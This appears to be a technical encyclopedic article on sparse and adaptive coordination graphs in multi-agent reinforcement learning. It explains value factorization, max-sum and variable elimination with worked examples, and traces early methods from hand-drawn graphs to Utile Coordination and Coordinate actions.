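# Sparse and adaptive coordination graphs in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning

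## What a coordination graph is and why its edges matter

A coordination graph shows which agents in a team need to choose their actions together. Each node is an agent, such as a robot, a sensor, a traffic light or a unit in a computer game. Each edge joins two agents whose actions together have a value that neither has alone. Carlos Guestrin, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr developed the idea for planning problems in the early 2000s. Researchers later applied it to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from the rewards their actions bring. Deep versions use neural networks to estimate the values.

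In early systems, a person drew the graph. Much of the research since then has tried to let the team find its own edges or change them from one moment to the next. Researchers call the set of edges the graph's topology, and call a graph sparse when it has few of the edges it could have. Sparsity can be measured as the share of possible edges removed. This is 0% for the complete graph, which joins every pair of agents, and 100% for a graph with no edges. Removing edges reduces the computation needed for each decision and can improve the decision, but it can also remove a dependency that the team needed.

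### One team, one reward

The usual formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the world is in a state *s*, which the agents may see only in part. Agent *i* receives an observation and picks an action $a_i$ from a finite set. Together, the *n* agents' actions form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The current state and the joint action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the team receives a single reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One observation rarely contains enough information to choose well, so each agent bases its choice on its history $\tau_i$, the record of what it has seen and done.

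*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) gives a typical example, a game in which eight hunters chase eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Each hunter sees only the five-by-five patch around itself.

What the team wants to know is how good each joint action is in the long run. The Q-function gives that number: the expected sum of discounted rewards if the team takes joint action *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

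$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Q-learning starts from a guess and, after each step, moves the estimate on the left towards the value on the right. Where agents cannot see the state, histories take its place. The team has to find the maximum both to act and to learn. It acts by taking the greedy joint action, the one with the highest estimated value, and it learns from the value of the greedy joint action in the next state. As Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, a team that searches badly for this action gathers poor experience and then trains on wrong targets.

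The search over joint actions is large. Eight agents with six actions each have $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, joint actions, and twenty agents with five actions each have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$.

One option is for each agent to learn values for its own actions only and treat its teammates as part of the environment. Such independent learners need little computation, but their teammates are learning too, so the same action in the same situation brings different results as training goes on. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, warn that this can keep agents from ever reaching the best policies. At the other extreme, a single joint learner estimates a value for every joint action. This avoids the problem of changing teammates, but the number of values grows exponentially with the number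 of agents, and the learner needs every agent's observations in one place. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, note that collecting these observations is often impossible once the agents are deployed.

### Utilities and payoffs

A coordination graph sits between the two. It writes the team's value as a sum of small pieces, a step that the literature calls value factorization:

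$$Q(\tau,a) = \sum_{i} q_i(a_i, \tau_i) \;+ \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} q_{ij}(a_i,\tau_i,\, a_j,\tau_j).$$

The second sum runs over *E*, the set of edges. The utility function $q_i$ is the part of the value that depends on agent *i*'s action alone. The payoff function $q_{ij}$ is the part that the edge between agents *i* and *j* adds, and it depends on both agents' actions. Böhmer and colleagues divide the first sum by the number of agents and the second by the number of edges, which makes the learned functions easier to transfer to another graph. A hyperedge can join three or more agents, but most of the deep methods use only pairwise edges.

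If *E* is empty, only the utilities remain, and the method is a value decomposition network (VDN). The team trains all the utilities together on the shared reward, and each agent then maximizes its own. At the other extreme, a single hyperedge containing the whole team is equivalent to the joint learner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, matches the coordination graph to a similar object from game theory, the graphical game, in which each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours. It also calculates that a chain of twenty agents with five actions each needs 19 payoff tables of 25 entries, or 475 numbers in total, compared with $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ for the unrestricted table.

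The decomposition is exact only if the true value is such a sum, and in general it isn't. Take three agents with actions 0 and 1 and a reward of 1 whenever an odd number of them choose 1. Whatever two of the agents do, the third decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, so the best pairwise fit over all eight joint actions is the constant one half, which captures none of the variation in reward.

Pairwise payoffs can still express some requirements that involve the whole team. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which exactly two of five drones must climb to relay a signal. If each drone climbs independently with the same probability, the best value is 0.4, and the team succeeds only 34.56% of the time. This figure assumes interchangeable drones, since drones with fixed identities could agree that numbers one and two always climb. A complete graph of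 pairwise payoffs can express the requirement if each drone gets a utility of 3 for climbing and each pair gets a payoff of −2 if both climb. The team's total is then highest with two climbers, at 4, compared with 3 for one or three climbers and −5 for five. The drones must then choose among the ten equally good pairs, which requires them to settle their choices in some order.

### Relative overgeneralization

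The best-known argument for edges concerns learning more than what a sum of individual utilities can express. For example, when two hunters have cornered a prey, the team might earn 1 if both try to catch it, lose 1 if only one tries, and get 0 if neither does. Wang and colleagues use this reward and penalty in Pursuit, a task in their MACO benchmark.

Let *p* be the probability that the partner joins in. An attempt is then worth

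$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

which is negative as long as *p* is below one half. Early in training the partner acts more or less at random. If it picks evenly among six actions, *p* is one sixth and an attempt looks worth −2/3. A hunter that keeps one number for each of its own actions learns to hold back. So does its partner, for the same reason, and as *p* falls towards zero the attempt comes to look worth −1. Both end up idle next to a prey that they could have caught together. This failure, in which agents avoid the best joint action because of the penalty when a partner doesn't join in, has the name relative overgeneralization.

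A payoff function on the edge between the hunters gives each of the four cases its own value: 1 if both try, −1 in each of the two cases where one tries alone, and 0 if neither does. Lone failures no longer lower the estimate for a joint attempt, and the greedy joint action is to try together. A sum of two separate utilities cannot reproduce these values, because the value of "both try" plus the value of "neither tries" would have to equal the sum of the two mixed cases, which here would mean 1 = −2. Utilities could still represent the right behaviour by scoring an attempt above every other action, but, as Böhmer and colleagues point out, the agents may be unable to learn that policy.

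Their experiment with the eight hunters supports this. A capture earned a reward of 10, and they varied the penalty for a lone attempt. With no penalty, the version without edges did as well as the complete graph. As the penalty grew, its results became inconsistent across eight training runs, and from a penalty of 1.5 upwards it failed completely, while the complete graph still converged to the best possible return. A penalty of 1.5 is small compared with the reward. By the same calculation as above, an attempt breaks even when the partner joins in with a probability of 1.5/11.5, about 13%. A partner that picks evenly among six actions would choose to join in about 17% of the time, but it must also be standing next to the same prey, which it rarely is early in training.

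An older alternative to edges is to make the learners optimistic. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this approach through hysteretic and lenient Q-learning, which reduce the effect of bad results so that one unhelpful partner does not spoil the estimate of a good action. The agents stay independent and exchange nothing. However, they may also discount bad results caused by the environment rather than by a partner. An edge's payoff function avoids this problem because it takes the partner's action as an input.

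### Three agents in a row

With payoffs on the edges, an agent can no longer choose by looking at its own numbers. Someone has to search for the greedy joint action, and a small example shows how. Three agents stand in a chain, 1–2–3, each with actions 0 and 1 and no utilities. The payoffs are these:

| Actions of the pair | Payoff on edge 1–2 | Payoff on edge 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
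| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 6 |

As a pair on their own, agents 1 and 2 would both choose action 0 for a payoff of 5. Agents 2 and 3 would both choose action 1 for a payoff of 6, but agent 2 can't take both actions. Checking all eight joint actions shows that (1,1,1) is best, with a total payoff of 4 + 6 = 10. The next best, (0,0,1) and (0,1,1), each have a total payoff of 6.

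*Variable elimination* finds the best joint action without listing all eight. It removes the agents one at a time, replacing each with a table of the most it can contribute for each combination of its neighbors' actions.

1. Agent 1 works out its best reply to each action of agent 2. If agent 2 plays 0, agent 1 plays 0 and the pair earns 5. If agent 2 plays 1, agent 1 plays 1 and the pair earns 4. Agent 1 hands over the table (5, 4) and drops out.
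2. Agent 2 does the same for each action of agent 3, adding in the table it has just received. If agent 3 plays 0, agent 2 can get 0 + 5 by playing 0 or 0 + 4 by playing 1, so it plays 0 for a total of 5. If agent 3 plays 1, the totals are 1 + 5 = 6 and 6 + 4 = 10, so it plays 1 for 10. It hands over (5, 10).
3. Agent 3 compares 5 with 10 and plays 1.
4. The choices now travel back. Agent 3 plays 1, so agent 2 plays 1, so agent 1 plays 1.

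Any elimination order gives an optimal result, but the order affects the amount of computation. Eliminating agent 2 first would have required computing its best response to every combination of actions by agents 1 and 3, creating a table that links two agents with no edge between them. Starting at an end of the chain avoids this. Dense graphs make such tables unavoidable, and the tables grow exponentially with the number of agents that a single elimination links.

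*Max-sum*, which some authors call max-plus, avoids these growing tables. All the agents stay in place and repeatedly send their neighbours short messages. The message from agent *i* to agent *j* has one number for each action of *j*. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, write it as

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big\{ q_i(a_i) + q_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mu_{ki}(a_i) \Big\},$$

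where *k* runs over the other neighbours of *i*. Put in words, it is the most that agent *i*, together with everyone behind it, can achieve if *j* picks $a_j$. Leaving out *j*'s own earlier message keeps *j* from hearing its own numbers back. Each agent then adds up its incoming messages and its utility and picks the action with the highest total.

In the example, all messages start at zero. In the first round, agent 1 sends agent 2 the pair (5, 4), the highest payoffs their shared edge can give if agent 2 plays 0 or 1, and agent 3 sends agent 2 the pair (1, 6). Agent 2's totals are 6 and 10, so it already prefers action 1. Agent 2 sends (5, 4) to agent 1 and (0, 6) to agent 3 in the same round, before it has received either neighbor's message, so each pair reflects only the edge it is sent along. If the agents stopped here, agent 1 would play 0 and the team's joint action would be (0,1,1),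 with a value of 6.

In the second round, agent 2 includes the messages it received in the first round. Its message to agent 1 becomes (6, 10), because the best total is 6 if agent 1 plays 0 and 4 + 6 = 10 if it plays 1. Its message to agent 3 becomes (5, 10). Now every agent prefers action 1, and further rounds change nothing. Two rounds were enough because the longest path in the chain has two edges, so agent 3's payoff took two steps to reach agent 1.

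On any graph without cycles, max-sum converges to the exact optimum. On a graph with cycles, an agent's message can travel around a cycle and return to the agent as if it were new information. The message values may then keep growing or oscillate, and neither convergence nor an optimal result is guaranteed. Kok and Vlassis subtract the average from each message to stop the growth, and they add a version that remembers the best joint action found so far. They compared max-sum with variable elimination on random graphs of 15 agents. With five actions each and about five neighbours per agent, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds per decision on average, while max-sum, stopped after 100 rounds, took 10.18 milliseconds. Variable elimination was faster when agents had fewer than about 2.5 neighbours on average. On the sparsest graphs, max-sum came close to the optimum within a few rounds. Its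 choices got worse as the graphs became denser, though the version with a memory recovered most of the loss. Even the densest of these graphs had only 37 of the 105 possible edges, so about 65% were missing. Finding the exact optimum on a complete graph is NP-hard, so a fast and exact alternative is unlikely.

The table shows what happens when edges are deleted from the three-agent chain and the agents choose actions using only the remaining edges. An agent with no edges has no reason to prefer either action, so some rows give a range.

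| Edge deleted | Share of edges removed | Joint action chosen | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | (1,1,1) | 10 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 67% | (0,1,1) or (1,1,1) | 6 or 10 | 4 or 0 |
| 2–3 | 67% | (0,0,0) or (0,0,1) | 5 or 6 | 5 or 4 |
| both | 100% | any | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

If agents without edges toss a coin, deleting edge 1–2 lowers the average payoff by 2, deleting edge 2–3 lowers it by 4.5, and deleting both lowers it by 6. The two single deletions leave equally sparse graphs, but deleting edge 2–3 loses more than twice as much because agent 2 then changes its action and agent 1 follows it into the wrong corner. Without edge 1–2, agents 2 and 3 still choose the right actions and only agent 1 has to guess.

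These losses assume that the payoffs stay fixed. A team that keeps learning after the cut can recover some of them. Once agents 2 and 3 reliably play 1, agent 1 can learn a utility that also favours 1, which makes edge 1–2 unnecessary. The team may not get that far, because it faces the same problem as the two hunters.

The chain has no edge between agents 1 and 3. Adding one with payoffs of exactly zero would not change any agent's choice, but learned payoffs are never exactly zero, and the edge would close a cycle. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) bounds the error in the team's value for tasks in which each agent's state depends only on its own actions. One term in the bound covers the mismatch between the true value and the factorized one. Another covers the mistakes of max-sum and is zero on trees.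 Further terms cover limited data and imperfect networks. Cutting an edge can shrink the max-sum term while enlarging the mismatch, so the team benefits if the edge contributed little to the value.

### What an edge costs

An edge costs messages, computation and parameters to learn, and how much each of these matters depends on where the team runs.

In every round max-sum has to pass through each node and each edge, so the number of steps per decision is proportional to

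$$\text{rounds} \times (\text{nodes} + \text{edges}).$$

For ten agents, the complete graph has 45 edges and needs 55 steps per round, while a tree has nine edges and needs 19. A star-shaped tree, with one agent in the middle, settles in two rounds and 38 steps, while a chain needs nine rounds and 171 steps. No number of rounds guarantees a right answer on the complete graph, so its designers just pick one. For robots or sensors that communicate by radio, these messages are the main burden, and Wang and colleagues give the messages and the computation as the reason to look for sparse graphs.

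Computing each message means searching a payoff table, which has $m^2$ entries when each agent has *m* actions. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) shows that the computation for one round of max-plus with pairwise payoffs scales with $m^2$, multiplied by the number of payoff functions and the largest number of them that involve any one agent. Böhmer and colleagues put the total for *k* rounds with *n* agents and $|E|$ edges at the order of $k\,m\,(n+m)\,|E|$. For eight agents with six actions each on a complete graph, eight rounds take roughly 19,000 operations, compared with 1.7 million joint actions to enumerate. A sparse graph reduces the number of operations, but it may save little time in a simulator on a single machine. Böhmer and colleagues found that the topology made little difference to their program's running time, because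 a graphics processor handles all the edges at once.

A method that stores payoffs in tables needs $m^2$ new entries per edge for every situation it distinguishes, where $m$ is the number of actions per agent. Neural methods usually share one network among all pairs of agents, so a new edge adds no weights, but it still adds payoffs to estimate. In some StarCraft battles each agent has 13 actions, so every edge has 169 payoffs. After each step, the team learns directly about only the payoff for the pair of actions it took. The other 168 estimates can stay wrong for a long time, and max-sum still includes them when it takes its maximum.

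### Payoff graphs and information graphs

The graphs described so far are *payoff graphs*, in which each edge represents a payoff and the team uses the graph to choose its actions jointly. Many recent papers use the term "coordination graph" for something else. Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as specifying which agents exchange information. The edges of such an *information graph* determine which agents receive each other's observations, or features computed from them. In the common procedure, as Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe it, the agents observe and pass messages along the edges, often through several layers of a graph neural network, so that they also receive information from their neighbours' neighbours. Each agent then acts on its own policy. Gupta, Hare and Milzman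 (2025), in *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise combine the agents' information with graph convolutions, and they describe the outcome as learning to reason implicitly about joint actions.

A graph neural network coordinates agents implicitly, because its messages are learned in training, whereas max-sum computes its messages by a fixed rule meant to find the best combination of actions. Böhmer and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a network would have to learn to perform the joint maximization, which would need extra training objectives and might not be feasible in practice.

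In the two-hunter example, an information edge can tell each hunter that the other is next to the prey. This helps only once the partner's behaviour depends on its position. At the start of training, the partner acts at random wherever it is, so *p* stays low and an agent that values only its own actions still assigns a low value to an attempt. A payoff edge lets the agents value a joint attempt differently from a lone one as soon as the first joint attempt succeeds. It also shares information between them, because the payoff function takes both agents' histories as input.

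Removing an edge also has a different effect in each type of graph. In a payoff graph, it removes a term from the sum, so the team can no longer evaluate that pair of actions jointly. In an information graph, it removes one of an agent's inputs, though the same information may still reach the agent through a third agent. A method that removes 80% of an information graph's edges reduces what the agents know when they choose actions, so its results are weak evidence of how a payoff graph would perform with 80% of its edges removed.

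## Hand-drawn graphs and a first test for adding edges (2001 to 2006)

The first coordination graphs depended on a designer who knew how the problem worked. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) assumes a factored Markov decision process, which is a planning problem whose state consists of many variables. Each variable's next value depends on only a few of the current variables and actions, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few of them. The designer supplies the probabilities and rewards, so the agents don't have to learn them. The difficulty is computing a good plan when there are far too many states and joint actions to list.

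### Edges from a known model

The test problem was a computer network with one agent per machine. Each machine is good, faulty or dead, and is also idle, running a process or finished with one. A finished process earns a reward of 1. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. At each step, each agent decides whether to reboot its machine, which repairs it but loses any running process. With 30 machines, there are more than $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions.

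The designer begins by choosing basis functions, simple functions that each look at a few state variables. A weighted sum of them approximates the long-run value of a state. For a basis function $h_j$ with weight $w_j$ and a local reward $r_j$, the matching piece of the team's value is

$$Q_j(x,a) = r_j(x,a) + \gamma\, w_j \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, h_j(x').$$

Two agents share an edge if both their actions affect the same piece. Suppose a basis function depends only on the status of machine 1. That machine's next status depends on whether agent 1 reboots it and on the current condition of its neighbours, so only agent 1's action matters and agent 1 can choose alone. A basis function that depends on the status of machines 1 and 2 together is affected by both agents' reboot decisions, so it creates an edge between them.

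The choice of basis functions therefore determines the graph's topology. With only single-machine functions, the graph has no edges. Adding a function for each pair of linked machines gives one edge per network link. For a star of 30 machines, the graph then has 29 of the 435 possible edges, so about 93% are missing.

To find the weights, Guestrin and colleagues solved a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. In its plain form, the program has one constraint for every combination of state and joint action. They replaced these with a much smaller equivalent set, built with the same steps as variable elimination. For a fixed network shape and set of basis functions, the running time grew linearly with the number of machines. Pair functions were still impractical on one layout, a ring of rings, because elimination created tables that were too large.

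Even the version without edges did clearly better than two earlier learning methods in which agents share rewards or values with their neighbours, and adding pair functions improved the result further. In the star network, the agent at the central server learned to reboot a faulty machine even in the middle of a process, while the outer agents waited until their process ended or their machine died. Guestrin and colleagues stress that they derive the coordination structure rather than impose it. They do derive the edges, but from a model and basis functions that a person has to provide.

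### Value rules

In a graph built this way, an edge is present in every state, even if the two agents affect each other in only a few. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) distinguish two kinds of structure that a planner can exploit: additive structure, where the value is a sum of local parts, and context-specific structure, where some dependencies hold only in certain situations.

Value rules capture the second kind. In *Context Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller define a value rule as a context and a number. The context fixes some state variables and some actions, and the number is added to the team's value whenever the context holds. In their example, two robots face each other, and the rule subtracts 1000 if both are in a narrow hallway and both drive forward.

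Before choosing actions, the agents discard every rule that does not fit the current state. Two agents share an edge only if a remaining rule involves both of their actions, so the two robots have an edge in the hallway but not when they are apart. When several rules apply at once, their numbers are added together.

An edge can also disappear while the team is working out its joint action. If one action is best for agent 1 whatever the others do, the rules for its other actions can be dropped, along with any edges they would have created between its neighbours. But managing sets of rules takes extra computation, so Guestrin and colleagues expect a clear gain over ordinary tables only in problems with a fair amount of context-specific structure.

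The topology now changes from state to state, but the designer still has to write down where each dependency holds.

### Learning the values by trial and error

Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, kept the graph and dropped the known model. They proposed three learning methods, one of them a form of Q-learning. Each agent *i* has a function $Q_i$ that depends on its own action, its neighbours' actions and a chosen part of the state. The sum of these functions is the team's value. After each step, the agents use variable elimination to find the greedy joint action in the next state, and every agent makes the update

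$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here α is the learning rate and *R* is the reward of the whole team. The term in brackets is the team's prediction error, the difference between its previous estimate of the return and its updated one. All agents receive the same error, including those that did not contribute to it.

Kok and Vlassis (2004), in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, gave each agent an error of its own:

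$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R_i(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a)\big].$$

The joint action $a^*$ is still the greedy one for the whole team, so $Q_i(s',a^*)$ is agent *i*'s share of the team's best total. This share may be less than the agent could get by maximizing its own value. The update requires an individual reward $R_i$ for each agent rather than only a single team reward, and the individual rewards must add up to the team reward. The agents also observe the state and can communicate.

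Kok and Vlassis stored the values as value rules. If a rule involves several agents, each agent counts an equal share of the rule's value towards its own $Q_i$. Each update to the rule uses the sum of those agents' errors.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in here, has three agents. In state *s*, a rule with value 10 joins agents 2 and 3, and a rule with value 6 concerns agent 1 alone. In the next state, under the greedy joint action, a rule with value 20 joins agents 1 and 2, and a rule with value 4 concerns agent 3 alone. The rewards are −8, 1 and 3 for agents 1, 2 and 3. The learning rate α is 0.3 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of the rule joining agents 2 and 3 then changes as follows.

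1. Agent 2's share of the rule is 5, and its share of the next state's value is 10. Its error is 1 + 0.9 · 10 − 5 = 5.
2. Agent 3's share of the rule is also 5, and its next value is 4. Its error is 3 + 0.9 · 4 − 5 = 1.6.
3. The errors add up to 6.6, so the rule rises by 0.3 · 6.6 = 1.98, from 10 to 11.98.

Agent 1's error in the same step was −8 + 0.9 · 10 − 6 = −5, but this does not affect a rule that does not involve agent 1. Under Coordinated Reinforcement Learning, all the agents would share the summed error, 5 + 1.6 − 5 = 1.6. The same rule's value would then rise by only 0.48, because agent 1's negative error would cancel most of the others' positive error.

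### Two predators and 1,248 marked states

Kok and Vlassis tested the method on a pursuit task. Two predators chase one prey on a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrap around, and each can move in four directions or stay put. They catch the prey when both stand next to it and exactly one of them moves onto its cell. Each then receives a reward of 37.5. A predator receives −50 for a collision, −5 for moving onto the prey without support, and −0.5 for any other step.

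The two predators can be in 99 · 98 = 9,702 combinations of positions relative to the prey. Kok and Vlassis marked a state as coordinated if the predators were at most two cells apart, or if neither was more than two cells from the prey. This gave 1,248 coordinated states, about 13% of the total. In those states the predators had a value for each of their 25 joint actions. In the other states each predator considered only its own action and the position of the prey. Two agents have only one possible edge, so this removed 87% of edges, averaged over states.

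The capture times below come from tests without exploratory moves, at the end of 500,000 training episodes and averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Average steps to capture | Values stored |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 16.86 | 97,020 |
| Hand-written policy | 14.43 | none |
| Sparse Cooperative Q-learning | 13.14 | 32,190 |
| Joint learner | 12.87 | 242,550 |

With an edge in 13% of states, the team came within 2% of the joint learner's time, and it learned faster than the joint learner because it had fewer values to estimate. The independent learners never settled on a policy, because each predator's rewards and penalties depended on its partner's action, but the predator recorded them under the same value whatever its partner did.

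Missing edges explain only part of the reduction in table size. Dropping joint actions in the uncoordinated states would roughly halve the joint learner's table, to 115,740 values, if the predators still tracked each other's positions there. The rest of the reduction comes from ignoring the distant partner's position. Kok and Vlassis attribute the slightly longer capture time to dependencies missing from their rules, since it may help to coordinate before the predators are close. They could have added more rules, but learning would have been slower.

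### One table per agent or one per edge

In 2006 Kok and Vlassis turned to larger teams, where the way the value is split matters more. In the agent-based version, each agent has a table over its own action and those of all its neighbours. With *m* actions per agent and *d* neighbours, the table has $m^{d+1}$ entries for each state. The edge-based version has one payoff table per edge, so the total size of the tables grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

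Rewards arrive per agent, however, and an agent with five neighbours cannot tell which of its edges earned a given reward. Kok and Vlassis tried two ways of dividing it. The *edge update* splits each agent's reward evenly over its edges and then treats every edge separately:

$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha\Big[\frac{R_i}{d_i} + \frac{R_j}{d_j} + \gamma\, Q_{ij}(s',a_i^*,a_j^*) - Q_{ij}\Big],$$

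where $d_i$ is the number of agent *i*'s neighbours. The *agent update* first works out an agent's error over all its edges together and then divides that error evenly among them. It therefore takes account of what the agent's other edges already explain.

The first experiment had a single state and 12 agents with four actions each, which gives about 17 million joint actions. Each edge had its own rewards for the actions of the two agents it connected. One special pair of actions earned between 5 and 15. If only one of the agents chose its action from that pair, they earned nothing. Any other pair earned between 0 and 10. Kok and Vlassis generated 480 random graphs with 7 to 30 of the 66 possible edges and gave the learners the true graph. The table shows the reward after 15,000 rounds as a percentage of the best possible.

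| Method | 82–89% of edges removed | 73–80% | 64–71% | 55–62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 87.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Random search that remembers its best result | 92.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Coordinated Reinforcement Learning | 41.1 | 44.2 | – | – |
| Agent-based tables, variable elimination | 100.0 | 99.8 | – | – |
| Edge-based tables, agent update, max-sum | 99.1 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
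| Edge-based tables, edge update, max-sum | 98.6 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 92.6 |

The agent-based tables gave the best results on sparse graphs but became impractical as the graphs grew denser. When agents had more than three neighbours on average, a run took over a day, so Kok and Vlassis reported no results for those graphs. For the densest group, the agent-based tables would have needed 33,792 values on average, compared with 440 for the edge-based tables. On these graphs, with edge-based tables, the edge update finished less than two percentage points above random search, while the agent update finished more than five points above it.

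Coordinated Reinforcement Learning did no better than choosing actions at random. Kok and Vlassis explain that every function receives the whole team's reward, so the sum overestimates the value and the estimates diverge. Their learning rate also contributed. With 12 functions and a rate of 0.2, each update moves the sum by 2.4 times the error. If the team repeats the same joint action, the next error is 1.4 times as large in the opposite direction. A rate below one sixth would have prevented this particular divergence, so the result is weak evidence against using a shared error.

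The second experiment was a sequential task whose reward the graph could not express exactly. Eight sensors stand in two rows of four, with two moving targets in the cells between them. Each sensor can focus on the cell to its left or right, or rest. Focusing gives a sensor a reward of −1. A target loses energy when at least three of the four sensors around it focus on it. After three such hits it disappears, and three sensors each receive a reward of 10. The graph had 16 of the 28 possible edges. Kok and Vlassis had to change the benchmark to give individual rewards, because the original returned only the team's total.

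Over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes, with exploration still on, the edge-based version with the edge update and max-sum earned a reward of 27.7 per episode. The agent-based tables earned 24.8, the joint learner 19.1 and the independent learners 6.0. A hand-coded optimal policy earned 38.5 under the same conditions. Pairwise tables cannot exactly represent a requirement for three sensors, yet they earned more than tables that could. The agent-based and joint learners finished episodes in fewer steps, 6.4 and 7.1 compared with 8.8 for the edge-based version, but they lost reward by focusing sensors unnecessarily. A sensor in the middle of a row has five neighbours, so its agent-based table has $3^6 = 729$ entries per state, compared with nine for each of its edges. With much longer training, the larger tables might have matched the edge-based version.

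In both experiments, the learners received a graph that a person had matched to the problem, so neither experiment shows how much a team loses if the graph is wrong. In 2004, Kok and Vlassis had listed learning the coordination requirements automatically as future work.

### Utile Coordination

Kok, Hoen and colleagues (2005) gave a first answer in *Utile coordination*. Their agents start with no edges and add them where experience shows a benefit. The method works on value rules, so an added edge applies only in the state where the evidence for it arose.

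1. Every agent begins as an independent learner, with rules for its own actions only.
2. As the agents act, they keep a second set of records. For each state and each joint action, they store the returns that followed, where a return is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. These records do not affect how the agents act.
3. For each state, the method compares two joint actions. One is the joint action with the highest average return on record. The other is the current greedy one, which results when each agent follows its own values.
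4. A t-test checks whether the difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance. A second measure, the effect size, checks whether the difference is large enough to matter.
5. If both checks succeed, the method adds a joint rule for that state. From then on the agents choose their actions there together.

To illustrate the t-test, suppose the best joint action and the greedy one are each tried ten times, with average returns of 60 and 50 and a standard deviation of 8 for both. The test statistic is $10 / (8\sqrt{2/10}) \approx 2.8$. At a significance level of 0.05 the critical value is about 2.1, so the state passes. With a standard deviation of 15 and the same averages, the statistic falls to about 1.5 and the state fails. The effect size guards against passing a state where the returns vary so little that even a trivial difference is significant.

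The separate records let the method escape relative overgeneralization because the successful combination has its own entry. A few chance joint attempts during exploration can show that the combination is valuable, even while both agents' individual values still favor other actions.

Kok and colleagues first tried the method on a small illustrative problem, where the agents visit every state often and soon have enough returns to compare statistically. The harder test was again a pursuit task with two predators and one prey. Kok and colleagues describe the resulting representation as compact because it models only the necessary coordination. With only two predators, however, the method had to learn when they should coordinate but did not have to choose which agents should coordinate with each other.

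The tests can also add unnecessary rules. In a task with 9,702 states, like the pursuit task of 2004, about 485 states would pass a single test at a significance level of 0.05 by chance, even if coordination made no difference anywhere. Choosing the best recorded joint action before testing it makes false positives more likely, while requiring a minimum effect size and skipping states with too few returns make them less likely. The method may also miss states where a rule would help.

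The larger obstacle is the amount of data the agents have to record during training. The final table of values they use to act is small, but to decide where it can be small, they first have to collect statistics on every joint action in every state. With 9,702 states and 25 joint actions, keeping ten returns for each combination would take about 2.4 million numbers, ten times the size of a joint learner's table. These records also grow exponentially with the number of agents, which the graph was supposed to avoid. With 12 agents and four actions each, there would be about 17 million joint actions to track in a single state.

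Collecting the returns also takes time. If each predator chooses evenly at random among its five actions on a fifth of its moves, a particular joint action that neither predator prefers comes up about once in 625 visits to a state. Collecting ten returns would therefore take about 6,250 visits. Both agents keep learning during this time, so the early returns reflect estimates of the next state's value that are out of date by the time of the test.

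Kok and colleagues proposed a filter so that agents would keep detailed statistics only for states where coordination seemed likely to help. An agent could do part of this filtering alone, because if the same individual action brings very different returns in a state, the partner's choice may matter there. Randomness in the environment also makes returns vary, so the filter could only suggest candidates for the full test. The researchers also proposed pruning joint rules that turned out to be unnecessary. A rule that was useful when the method added it can become unnecessary as the agents learn and their behaviour elsewhere changes.

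## Agents that choose their partners in each situation (2009 to 2013)

Utile Coordination had to record returns for every joint action before it could add a rule. A less demanding approach is to give each agent a small penalty for consulting a teammate and let it learn where consulting is worth the penalty. Melo and Veloso (2011), in *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions*, apply this approach to teams whose members affect each other only in a few places, which they call interaction areas.

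In the main example, two robots move through two rooms connected by a one-cell doorway. Each robot has 21 possible positions, so the pair has 441 joint positions. The team earns 1 when a robot reaches its goal and loses 20 when both robots are in the doorway. The interaction area is the doorway and the cell on each side of it, which covers nine of the 441 joint positions, or 2%.

Each robot has an extra action, Coordinate, which reduces its reward by 0.1. When a robot chooses this action, it tries to find out where its teammate is. If it succeeds, it picks an ordinary move using a second table of values, which takes both positions into account. The robot learns the value of Coordinate as it does for any other action, so it learns to use Coordinate only where the information raises its reward by more than the penalty.

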